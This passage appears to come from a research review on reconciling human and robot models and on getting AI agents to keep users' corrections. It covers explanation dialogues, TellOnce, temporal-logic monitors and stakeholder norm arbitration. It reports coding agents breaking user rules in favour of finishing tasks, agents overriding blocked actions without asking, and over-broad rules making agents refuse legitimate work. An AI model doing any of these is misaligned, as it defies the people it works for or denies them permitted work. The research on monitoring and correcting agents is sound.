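Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method by deleting random parts of a robot's model to create the human's version. With ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanation contained two or three changes in a block-stacking task and one or two in a planetary rover task. On the slowest of four block-stacking problems, finding such an explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

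A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. For example, the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, and it crouches automatically when it tucks. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that driving also requires crouching, she will expect a separate crouch, and the plan will look wrong to her again. A longer explanation, that driving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch, keeps working whatever else she learns.

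There may also be several smallest explanations. Suppose the lease bans noise before nine too, and Rosa hasn't read it. Either rule explains the delay, but she would have to dispute each with a different person. If the robot mentions only Ben's rule and she persuades him to drop it, the robot will still wait until nine, just as the hospital robot stayed out of the ward after losing one of its two bans. A robot that expects an objection should therefore mention both rules.

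The definition also treats physical facts and norms alike. A person who learns that a robot will topple over unless it tucks in its arm has good reason to accept the plan. But Rosa learns only that the robot has a certain rule, which lets her predict its behaviour but doesn't show that the rule is right. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might negotiate a change to the robot's model instead, but they develop only changes to the person's model.

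### Finding out what the user believes

They also assume that the robot knows the person's model. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) drops this assumption and lets the robot discover the differences between the two models through dialogue. Both models are written as logic programs. The robot proposes a plan and an explanation. The person can accept the plan, reply that part of the explanation doesn't apply to her model, say why the plan wouldn't work, or offer a shorter one.

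In their example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot's plan has four steps: unstack A, put it down, pick up B, and stack it on A. The person thinks the last step is enough. The robot tells her that it must be holding B first, so she suggests picking up B and then stacking it. The robot replies that nothing may be on top of a block it picks up. Her shortest plan now has four steps too, and she agrees.

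She still has a wrong idea of what unstacking requires, but neither side notices because it doesn't affect this plan. So agreement about one decision is weak evidence that two models match. The person also makes all the corrections. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) has a similar one-way loop, in which the agent refutes the human's plans one by one until none are left.

### Four moves and a public record

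Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the user argue back. The robot has a set of formulas in ordinary propositional logic, without temporal operators. The user has a set too, but hers represents what she thinks the robot believes, and it may be empty. Neither can see the other's set. An argument is a consistent set of formulas that proves a claim, with nothing superfluous in it, and a counterargument is one that contradicts it. There are four moves:

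- Query: the user asks the robot to justify its decision or, later, a premise it has used.
- Support: the robot gives an argument for whatever she has just queried.
- Refute: either side gives a counterargument to something the other has argued.
- Understand: either side acknowledges the other's arguments. This move is available only to a side that has no other.

Each side has a commitment store, a public record of its moves and arguments. Neither side may repeat an argument, but each may use the other's recorded arguments against it. The dialogue ends when the user makes the "understand" move. This always happens eventually because both sets are finite, so the sides run out of new arguments.

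Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the moves with abstract letters, but Rosa could have a dialogue with the same structure. She queries why the robot isn't vacuuming. It replies that today is Saturday, that it is before nine, and that it doesn't vacuum at that time on Saturdays. Rosa refutes this by saying that guests are coming this morning, so the robot has to vacuum. The robot counters that the visit is cancelled. When she queries that, it replies that the calendar is empty today, which means the visit is cancelled. Rosa then uses the robot's own premise that today is Saturday. The visit is a calendar entry that repeats every Saturday, so the calendar can't be empty. The robot has no counterargument and makes the "understand" move, and Rosa, who has nothing to add, does the same.

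The robot couldn't answer Rosa's last objection, but it still doesn't vacuum. Vasileiou and colleagues would count this dialogue as a success, and they prove that every finished dialogue succeeds. Success means Rosa can add the robot's arguments to her set, remove whatever contradicts them, and then derive the robot's decision. In their example, one of the formulas the user removes is the basis of her unanswered objection.

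Rosa's set describes the robot's beliefs, not her own, so she can know that the robot thinks the calendar is empty and still expect her guests. This is why Vasileiou and colleagues chose the word "understand" instead of "agree". But the method is inadequate for correcting a robot, because the dialogue aims only at the person's understanding and never changes the robot's rules, however good her objection is. The objection is still on record, where somebody who can edit the rules could find it.

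*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues, 2026) calls for agents whose decisions are "contestable and revisable", and proposes combining formal argumentation with language models. This is an untested research agenda. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that formal guarantees hold only if the program has extracted people's arguments accurately and completely.

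### The robot that was offline

Vasileiou and colleagues first tested the dialogue with programs as both robot and user. They generated rule sets of 16 sizes at four levels of conflict and ran each combination five times. To estimate understanding, they measured how similar the user's set was to the robot's, counting both shared formulas and shared conclusions. They compared the dialogue with an older method that gives a single explanation.

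In the largest test with the most conflict, the dialogue raised similarity by 67.6%, compared with 37.8% for the single explanation. It also took 556 moves, far more than a person would tolerate. Vasileiou and colleagues report that the dialogue "consistently outperformed" the single explanation, but in their results it was ahead in 62 of the 64 combinations.

They then recruited 100 people online, 97 of whom finished the study. The participants read about Roomie, a new home robot whose app showed that it was disconnected from the internet. All of them asked why. One group got a single explanation, while the other could choose from four prepared follow-up questions and stop at any time. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong and rated their satisfaction.

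| Group | People | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant. But each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 1.00 on average. The people who got the single explanation did much worse than that, which means something in the story or the explanation led them to wrong answers. A better explanation might have made the difference between the groups much smaller. People also chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have been more interested.

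The study is good evidence that follow-up questions help people find out what a robot knows. It doesn't show what happens when the person is right, because Roomie was correct about its licence, battery and app. The participants also chose prepared objections instead of making their own, and none of them disputed a norm.

In *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), the agent learns from the dialogue, but only about the person. It assigns probabilities to the beliefs Rosa might have. If she says she is 80% sure of an argument, the agent adjusts these probabilities so that the possibilities consistent with the argument add up to 80%. When the agent makes an argument, it uses her stated trust in that argument in a similar way. It could learn that Rosa firmly expects guests without expecting any itself.

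### Letting the robot learn too

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose that the robot and the person both update what they know by exchanging facts about the task, their surroundings, their abilities and their preferences. This starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. A language model then decides whose knowledge is incomplete and which fact to add. If the robot was missing the fact, it updates its planning model and describes the change. If the person was missing it, the robot tells her. Either way, she repeats what the robot said to confirm that she understood.

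The planned experiment involves hosting a dinner party, from choosing a dish to loading the dishwasher. The researchers would count the facts they would need to edit to make the two models match, and the facts they would need to edit to make the person's model match the truth. They would also measure workload, acceptance and trust. The paper reports no results from this experiment.

In this design, both sides start with correct but incomplete information, so neither has to concede anything. The researchers define the truth as everything they initially told either side. Combining what Rosa and the robot know would work well for the calendar and Ben's shifts. It would work less well for the rules "vacuum before guests arrive" and "don't vacuum before nine", which conflict if the guests are due at half past eight, because the combined list would include both rules but not which one matters more.

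*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does let the user contradict the robot, and the robot accepts the correction. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model searches the robot's models for the reason, such as an object it hasn't detected or a condition recorded as unmet. The user can accept or reject the explanation. If she says "But the microwave is open!", the robot overwrites its belief that the door is closed.

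When an object is missing, the robot first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, it adds the object anyway, and the user steers the arm towards the object to show its position. Deferring to her makes sense here because she can see the object and shares control of the arm. But she can correct only specific facts about the current scene. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill often takes an expert. Besch and colleagues leave conflicting goals to future work.

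They tested the explanations and suggestions in 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The robot correctly explained every missing object and 79% of unmet conditions. Its suggestions for recovering from a missing object were right 78% of the time. Some errors came from the robot's internal names, such as a kitchen cabinet labelled "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the share of unmet conditions explained correctly from 79% to 92%. The researchers haven't yet run a user study, and they didn't measure how often a user's correction would be wrong.

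Overwriting a belief also erases the evidence of a disagreement. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) instead labels each fact as confirmed by both sources, reported only by the human, recorded only by the machine, or conflicting, and records where it came from. The paper criticises earlier work on model reconciliation for assuming that somebody already knows the true state of the world. Under this scheme, the robot could record both that Rosa expects guests and that its calendar is empty, and check before acting on either.

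### Following the outcome instead of the instruction

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, separate what a person wants from what she believes about the robot's world. They work with numerical rewards, not temporal-logic rules. In their simplest example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that seems right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch, so no single reward works in both her model of the world and the robot's. Her expectations, "reach the safe state" and "avoid the unsafe one", do carry over from one model to the other.

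The robot therefore treats her reward as a clue to her expectations. The method has four steps:

1. In the person's model, the program finds the states that every best plan visits. These may be her goals.
2. It also finds the states that no best plan visits. She may want the robot to avoid some of them.
3. In the robot's model, it looks for a plan that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the other states on the list.
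4. If there is no such plan, it asks about the states that cause the problem, for example "Do I need to avoid this?", and tries again with her answers.

Suppose Rosa tells the robot to vacuum at seven. She thinks Ben is away for the weekend, so she doesn't mention waking him. The robot knows he is asleep next door and asks whether it has to avoid waking him. If she says yes, it can wait, relying on its own view of the facts and Rosa's view of what matters instead of following her literal instruction. This suggests that a robot should ask about outcomes when it learns a norm. If Ben's shifts changed, "don't vacuum before nine" might no longer be the right rule, but "don't wake Ben" still would be.

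Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of small grid world, with a program answering the robot's questions. Depending on the grid, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, and it took less than four minutes on average even for the largest. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that infers the intended reward without asking questions. That method violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. Any plan their method finds is guaranteed to violate none, but only if the robot knows the person's model and the person answers correctly. Their method also doesn't tell the person that her model is wrong, so Rosa might go on thinking that Ben is away.

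*Goal Alignment* (2023) makes the general point that whatever a user tells a system reflects her beliefs about that system. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) applies this to language models and finds that asking clarifying questions substantially improved their performance in some domains. Guessing seems to be a poor substitute for asking. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), which uses "expectation alignment" more loosely, the best model anticipated only about 40% of what users expected, even when allowed many more guesses than the average user had expectations.

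### Missing facts and rejected rules

Extra information helps only if someone lacks it. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio. When its owner asks why, the right answer depends on what one of them knows and the other doesn't.

| The owner's position | What would help |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know that the cake is too big for the fridge | Telling her about the size |
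| She thinks the hallway is just as cool as the patio | Telling her the temperature outside |
| She knows both facts but thinks cakes don't belong outside | Changing the robot's rule |

The robot that Spillner and colleagues propose uses defeasible rules with priorities. It keeps track of which facts and rules its owner has stated, used or accepted without complaint, and answers with the part of its reasoning that has the least support from her. She can teach it new rules and change some existing ones, such as whether guests take off their shoes, but she can't change basic safety rules. Spillner and colleagues haven't evaluated the proposal. Even if the robot picks the right rule to mention, it hasn't determined whether the owner was unaware of the rule or disagrees with it.

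The robot could find out by giving Rosa the missing information and asking whether she still objects. Suppose it tells her that Ben is asleep after a late shift and has asked for quiet until nine. If she says "Oh, then wait", she only lacked that information. If she says that Ben moved to day shifts last month, the robot didn't know about the change, and it should ask Ben whether he still needs the rule.

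Rosa might instead say that a clean hall for her guests matters more than an hour of Ben's sleep. She and the robot would then agree on the facts but rank the norms differently. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which classifies failures in negotiations between agents, makes a similar distinction. It doesn't count a dispute as a mismatch of models if both sides understand the task the same way but want the same scarce resource.

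The robot could still help by showing Rosa what her ranking would lead to, as the shopping robot did when its owner said "suppose". This would be a step towards two-way reconciliation, because the robot would work through her rules as well as explain its own. She might change her mind if she saw that the robot would also vacuum at six whenever she had guests for breakfast. If she doesn't, and Ben still wants to sleep, the robot has to know whose ranking to follow.

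## Coding agents that must remember a correction

If Rosa tells her robot that Ben has moved to day shifts, she expects it to behave differently every Saturday from then on. Developers also expect coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, to remember corrections. They usually write standing instructions in a rules file that the agent reads at the start of each session. According to a survey cited in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), 78% of developers change such rules to correct the agent's errors, mostly by adding another prohibition. But the file doesn't force the agent to comply. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives its rules file as context, not as enforced configuration.

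Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often agents break rules they have been given, and built a program, also called TellOnce, to prevent it. In temporal logic, the complaint "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping" would be roughly G(stop → ¬debugFiles). TellOnce stores rules in ordinary language instead of temporal logic, and checks them with code or another language model.

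### Having a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues started with 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which an agent violated one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks, and used the other 123 to build the agents' memories and rule libraries. The prompts didn't mention the preferences being tested. The table gives the average for six models.

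| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in words | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules in words | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scopes and checks | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Leaving out irrelevant rules didn't help, so finding the right rule in a long list wasn't the agents' main problem. The comparison with Mem0 is less informative, because the researchers wrote the 29 rules by hand while Mem0 worked from the original corrections. All the preferences also came from one person.

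Other studies found similar gains from checking. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites ContextCov, a system that raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning instructions into executable checks. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes a coding agent submit evidence, such as unit tests, that it has followed each rule before it can start the next step. In an evaluation of 36 coding sessions, the program raised rule following from 51% to 80%.

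### From an objection to a tested check

TellOnce processes a user's message in six steps, most of which use a language model:

1. **Detection.** It reads the message by itself and decides whether it might contain a correction. If in doubt, it continues.
2. **Interpretation.** It reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is rejecting and what is still acceptable. It has to support its reading with exact quotations from her message.
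3. **Duration and scope.** "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary instruction, so TellOnce doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If the meaning is still unclear after a search of the earlier conversation, TellOnce stores nothing.
4. **Reconciliation.** It compares the correction with the stored rules and keeps, revises, replaces or adds a rule. It attaches exceptions to the rule they modify, and removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.
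5. **Compilation.** It writes code to check simple rules that apply everywhere, such as a word limit. For rules that need judgement, it writes criteria for a language model to apply.
6. **Testing.** It writes between three and nine example cases, including some that comply, some that violate the rule and at least one to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers, and then the check runs on all of them. TellOnce activates the check only if all the results agree. After three failed attempts, it keeps a clear rule as unchecked guidance and leaves an ambiguous one inactive.

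The fourth step would have helped the shopping robot's owner, who couldn't make an exception for a watch she had already paid for. TellOnce also distinguishes "be detailed this time", which leaves a stored preference for short answers unchanged, from "from now on, be more detailed", which revises it.

In one example, a user asks the agent to preserve comments that explain why a project needs a workaround. The program contains a retry, with a comment explaining that an old proxy server closes idle connections. TellOnce's check passes if the agent rewords the comment, but fails if the agent keeps the retry and deletes the reason. If TellOnce has no record of the original comment, the check returns "unknown" and doesn't block anything.

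TellOnce can check an action before it happens, a file after the agent changes it, and a reply before the user sees it. It can block a proposed action, but it can only ask the agent to revise a changed file or a reply, at most three times per message in the main experiments. The agent can appeal against a judgement once per reply. A successful appeal clears that output but doesn't change the rule, so the same dispute could come up again in the next task.

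Zhou and colleagues tested some of these steps separately. Out of 192 instructions, the program correctly stored none of the 48 temporary ones and none of the 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones, and two independent judges agreed that it had captured the full meaning of 105. Updating old rules was harder. In 16 real corrections, the program chose the right kind of update 15 times, but it got both the kind of update and the rule to change right only 13 times. In a set of 31 rules, it correctly identified 19 that it couldn't reliably check and produced a fully working check for 8 of the other 12.

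### Later tasks without the user

The main experiments tested whether corrections carry over to new tasks. Three simulated users, each with a fixed profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions, corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, where the agent answers questions and edits files in a workspace that changes over time, and from MemoryArena, which supplied travel-planning requests. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem is another memory system, and Zoro is Ma and colleagues' program.

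| Model and tasks | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Zoro | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 99.3% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 100.0% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 57.8% | 12.6% |
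| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 percentage points of the best alternative. Its lead over PGMem for GPT-5.6 Sol on travel is too small to mean much, since TellOnce's rates for the three users had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The poor results for Zoro are weak evidence against Zoro's design, which relies on a developer to review evidence and add notes, because nobody did this during the test.

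The checks explain only part of the improvement. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna all of TellOnce's learned rules as plain text reduced its violation rate on ClawArena from 99.8% to 54.6%. Selecting the relevant rules and checking them reduced it further to 34.7%. On travel, the rules alone reduced the rate from 56.5% to 16.8%, and the rest of the system reduced it only slightly more, to 13.6%. Learning a clear rule mattered more than checking it in these cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, the rest of the system contributed more than the rules, with a reduction of 17.5 points compared with 12.5.

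One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, applied the checks that needed judgement and scored the preferences. It wasn't told which method it was scoring, but if it consistently misread a preference, the agent could get credit for following the misreading. The scoring also counted a question as free of violations when the model couldn't tell whether there were any.

To see how realistic the simulation was, Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with five real researchers at 790 moments in their conversations. The simulated users objected at 95.3% of the moments when the researchers had, and kept quiet at 94.0% of the others. But their objections matched the researcher's complaint only 66.8% of the time. Simulated users therefore seem good at noticing that something is wrong but less reliable at identifying the problem.

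The simulated users also had settled preferences from the start. A real developer may object before working out what she wants, change her mind after a month, or forget an exception until it matters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied rule changes mainly in small separate tests, not over long periods of changing preferences. Because they froze the rules before the test tasks, nobody could object to a rule that TellOnce had learned wrongly.

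### A deleted rule that comes back

TellOnce learns from what users say. An agent that learns temporal-logic norms from behaviour must also deal with old demonstrations that still support a rule after somebody has corrected it.

Suppose a coding agent has watched ten sessions in which a developer ran the tests directly before each commit, the step that saves a set of changes. It learned G(X commit → test), which has the same form as the rule about knocking directly before each entry. The tests now take an hour, so the developer tells the agent it no longer has to run them before committing. A month later, a software update makes the agent relearn its norms from the same ten sessions.

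Assume that the learner compares this norm with having no rule about tests, and gives them even odds at the start. Without a rule, it would expect to see a test before the commits in half of all sessions, so each of the ten sessions doubles the odds in favour of the norm. The final odds are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. The agent could have stored the developer's correction in three ways:

- **Editing the formula.** The agent deleted the norm from its list. The learner doesn't read that list, so it gets odds of 1,024 to 1 again and the norm comes back.
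- **Adding a labelled trace.** The developer marked the run {edit}; {commit} as acceptable. The norm forbids this run, so a learner that trusts every label can't return to it. If the learner assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, the label reduces the odds by a factor of only 0.95/0.05 = 19, to about 54 to 1, and the norm comes back. It would take three such runs to turn the odds against it, if the learner treats their errors as independent.
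- **Shifting the prior.** The agent made the norm 10,000 times less likely before looking at any sessions. The odds are then about 1 to 10, and the correction survives. But if somebody finds four more old sessions in the archive, the odds rise to 16,384 to 10,000 and the norm comes back.

A deletion or a lower prior may also affect just one formula. The ten sessions also fit ¬commit U test, which means that no commit may happen until a test has run. If the learner chose this formula instead, the developer would still have to wait an hour before the first commit. The labelled run violates both formulas, so it rules out both. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses labels in this way to refine safety rules written by experts.

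The labelled run is the best of the three here if the learner treats it as certain. The agent could also keep the deletion as a permanent constraint on future learning. *Agent Gym* (2026) lets people switch off a rule without deleting it, which preserves a record of the change. A learner could compare each new formula with the switched-off rules. It would have to compare the runs they permit, because a formula written differently can express the same norm.

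Testing before every commit made sense when the tests were fast, so the old sessions weren't mistakes. But the policy has since changed, and the learner should stop using those sessions as evidence about current testing policy. A common safeguard against bad updates could block this correction. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), an agent accepts new preference rules only if they do at least as well on the cases it has already processed. If the old cases keep their old answers, "test before committing" scores ten out of ten and its replacement scores zero, even though the user really has changed their mind.

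### Corrections that spread too far or not far enough

A correction that lasts can still have the wrong scope. If the run the developer labelled changed only a help page, the learner might conclude that the agent may skip tests for documentation but not for code.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has an example that shows how a rule can be applied too broadly. A travel-booking agent may not book a flight from x to y once a check shows that the distance between them is less than 500 km. In LTL, the rule is G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y)). Suppose the agent learned this from a manager who objected to a short flight, but its program dropped x and y. After checking one short route, the agent would refuse to book any more flights, including the paper's 700 km trip from Toronto to Chicago.

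The agent could easily interpret the complaint about debug files too narrowly. If it stores "delete debug.log in this project", it will leave the same kind of file behind in the next project, or under another name in this one. The user then has to repeat the correction even though the agent remembered it.

People tend to notice when a rule is too broad, because the agent refuses something reasonable or does unnecessary work. A rule that is too narrow is harder to notice, because it doesn't apply in cases where it should. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents follow software projects' policies, warns that an overly narrow condition hides violations, so it doesn't count "inapplicable" as a pass. The main TellOnce experiments, by contrast, counted violations of preferences that applied, so an agent could often follow a rule where it didn't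 belong without affecting its score.

Both errors become more common as rules accumulate. With 47 rules, TellOnce selected 93.3% of the relevant ones, and 84.8% of those it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. A developer whom Ma and colleagues interviewed had also noticed that a bloated rules file led the agent to start "applying things where it shouldn't".

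Zoro lets users correct scope by attaching a note to the place where the agent applied a rule badly. At the end of the session, a language model uses these notes to refine the rules, but it still has to infer how broadly each change should apply. TellOnce avoids some wrong inferences by storing nothing when the scope is unclear, but the user may then have to complain again. Asking "Should I do this in your other projects too?" would often establish the scope.

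### Temporal rules that people can edit

Several recent systems use temporal logic to control language models. VeriPlan (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), one of the easiest for ordinary users to edit, is built for tasks such as planning a week or cooking several dishes. It turns a user's request into LTL rules and translates them back into English. The user then confirms each rule or has it regenerated, and sets a slider for how strictly to enforce it. A model checker tests the language model's plan against the rules and reports any violations, after which the user can change the rules or sliders and try again. In a study with 12 people, this process improved users' ratings of the plans' quality and of their control over them. However, VeriPlan only checks plans, not actions as they happen.

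A user who sees only the English version of a rule can confirm it without noticing that the formula is wrong. One of VeriPlan's examples is the rule that nobody may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. Its formula is G(¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients). The G applies the "until" again at every step, including after the mixing. Taken literally, the formula allows browning the meatballs only at a step when the ingredients are also being mixed. The correct formula omits the G.

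ContrAgent, the program in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), checks an agent's actions as it works. It uses LTLf rules that people write by hand or that a language model translates from policy documents, and it puts the translated formulas back into words for human review. Before using the rules, it checks whether an agent can satisfy them all together and, if not, reports the smallest conflicting groups, which would help somebody add a rule without breaking the old ones. If an agent then tries to issue a refund without approval, ContrAgent can block the call and tell the agent which step is missing.

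In tests on seven kinds of customer service, ContrAgent raised the agent's rate of correctly refusing forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. Putting the rules in the prompt raised correct refusals to 94% but lowered success on permitted tasks to 64%. An agent that has a rule only as text may therefore apply it too widely as well as ignore it.

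MENTOR also translates written procedures into LTL, and it tests the translation much as TellOnce tests its checks. One language model writes the formulas, and another writes example traces and labels them. If the two disagree, the first model revises the formulas or contests the label. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the formulas capture every requirement. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested a less strict control that blocks a forbidden action with a warning but allows it if the agent tries exactly the same action again. This improved compliance in five of seven models, and the agents rarely repeated a blocked action, but they could override a rule without asking anyone.

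Amazon Web Services sells a product with editable temporal rules. Its documentation, *Temporal policies*, describes rules written in Dogwood, a policy language with operators that refer to earlier events in an agent's session. One example rule lets an agent sell shares only if somebody approved the sale within the previous hour. Customers can first log a rule's decisions without enforcing them, which is similar to telling the shopping robot "suppose".

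When somebody adds or changes a temporal rule, AWS ends the active sessions it affects, and new sessions start with an empty history. This avoids the confusion that arose when the shopping robot applied a rule to a trip it had finished before its owner added the rule. But it also erases events that still matter. If a manager approves a sale at 10:00 and a colleague edits an unrelated temporal rule at 10:10, the agent needs a new approval. The same edit would also reset the count toward a limit of five sales per session, making the approval rule stricter but the sales limit more lenient.

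The person talking to the agent usually can't make such edits. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams write the rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) also uses LTL to monitor language models and intervene before they break a rule. There, the "user" who specifies the rules is the company that develops the product or an outside developer or evaluator, so a customer who thinks a rule is wrong would still have to persuade one of them to change it.

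## Who may overrule a learned rule

In a home, several people and institutions may have a claim on the same rule, so it can be harder to know whom to persuade than when a customer dislikes a company's rule. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Possessing marijuana is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

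The researchers propose a component, named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience, that stores a separate set of norms for each stakeholder. The norms are if-then rules, not temporal-logic formulas, and are labelled with the values they promote.

| Stakeholder | Norms | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly. Tell the parents about bad behaviour. Once they know, don't alert the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
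| Manufacturer | Do good to customers. Don't report them to the police unless the law requires it. | Good to customers, privacy |
| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law. Alert the police to illegal behaviour. | Health, legality |

### Combining the stakeholders' arguments

The component reaches a decision in four steps:

1. It chains norms and observations into arguments. The law's norms lead to "alert the police", while the family's and the manufacturer's lead to "don't alert the police". The teenager adds that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.
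2. It records which arguments attack each other. The arguments for and against alerting the police do so directly. The teenager's argument attacks the law's, and an observation that the smoking is recreational attacks the teenager's.
3. It finds the largest sets of arguments that can stand together, meaning that no member attacks another and the set counters every attack from outside. There are two such sets here. One contains the law's argument, the other contains the family's and the manufacturer's, and both contain the observation.
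4. It compares the values behind the sets and chooses the set that ranks higher.

Without the observation, the teenager's argument would defeat the law's, leaving only one set, and the home wouldn't call the police. Stakeholders can therefore sometimes settle a dispute over facts without being ranked.

With the observation, the result depends on the fourth step. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers and health. Liao and colleagues give two ways of comparing sets of values. With a complete ranking like this one, the first compares the highest value on each side, and the second compares the lowest. Under the first, legality wins, so the home alerts the police. The second gives a tie because both sides appeal to health, the lowest-ranked value.

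Suppose the parents had left the health label off their norm. The lowest value on their side would then be "good to customers", which ranks above health, so under the second comparison the home wouldn't call the police. The parents would do better by giving fewer reasons. Whoever picks the comparison method can therefore influence the outcome as much as whoever ranks the values.

### Ranking stakeholders only as a last resort

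*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) drops the fixed ranking because people may not agree on one. Its example is a smart speaker in Norway that picks up evidence that many lives are in danger. The program goes through up to four levels and can stop at the first one where no obligations conflict.

| Level | What the program does | Advice to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each stakeholder separately | Law: obey the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: record without permission. |
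| 2 | Combines their arguments | Either record without permission and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Combines their norms, which can produce new arguments | Three incompatible options |
| 4 | Ranks the stakeholders for this situation | Obey the law, including data-protection law, and report the danger |

The third level can produce arguments that no stakeholder could make alone. One of the manufacturer's norms establishes that it does business legally in Norway, and one of the law's norms requires such businesses to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. Together, these norms create a duty to follow the GDPR. This new duty makes the dispute worse, because the speaker now has three options instead of two. In a variant, the law instead permits legal businesses not to protect users' privacy. The third level then settles the dispute,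 because permissions count as exceptions to obligations.

At the fourth level, the program uses rules about whose norms take priority. The law outranks the manufacturer whenever a device collects data. It outranks the household only when there is a danger; otherwise the household outranks it. Because there is a danger in this case, the household's privacy norm loses. The duty to report the danger is also a household norm, and the privacy norm had defeated it at the first level. The law's priority therefore decides which of the two household norms the speaker follows.

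Liao and colleagues prevent a stakeholder from gaining priority just through its own opinion of the situation. But they take the ranking rules as given, so whoever writes those rules decides the hardest cases. The designer must also list which obligations conflict. In the example, protecting privacy conflicts with obeying the law but not with following the GDPR, which is itself a law. A household might reasonably object to that list before objecting to any ranking.

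A stakeholder would have to object in advance, because the program works from norms that a knowledge engineer has already collected from each stakeholder, and people amend them offline. The norms are public, so stakeholders can scrutinise one another's. The paper proves properties of the method and works through examples, but it doesn't test whether real stakeholders would accept the results.

### A taxi with a switch for each norm

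Alcaraz adapts this architecture for agents that learn by trial and error. Each time a simulated taxi acts, a program checks whether it failed to comply with a norm. If it did, models of the stakeholders supply arguments for and against an exception. For example, one norm forbids the taxi from stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains an exception for taxis, but the police's model contains an argument that defeats this exception if there is a parking space nearby. In that case, the norm stands and the taxi has violated it.

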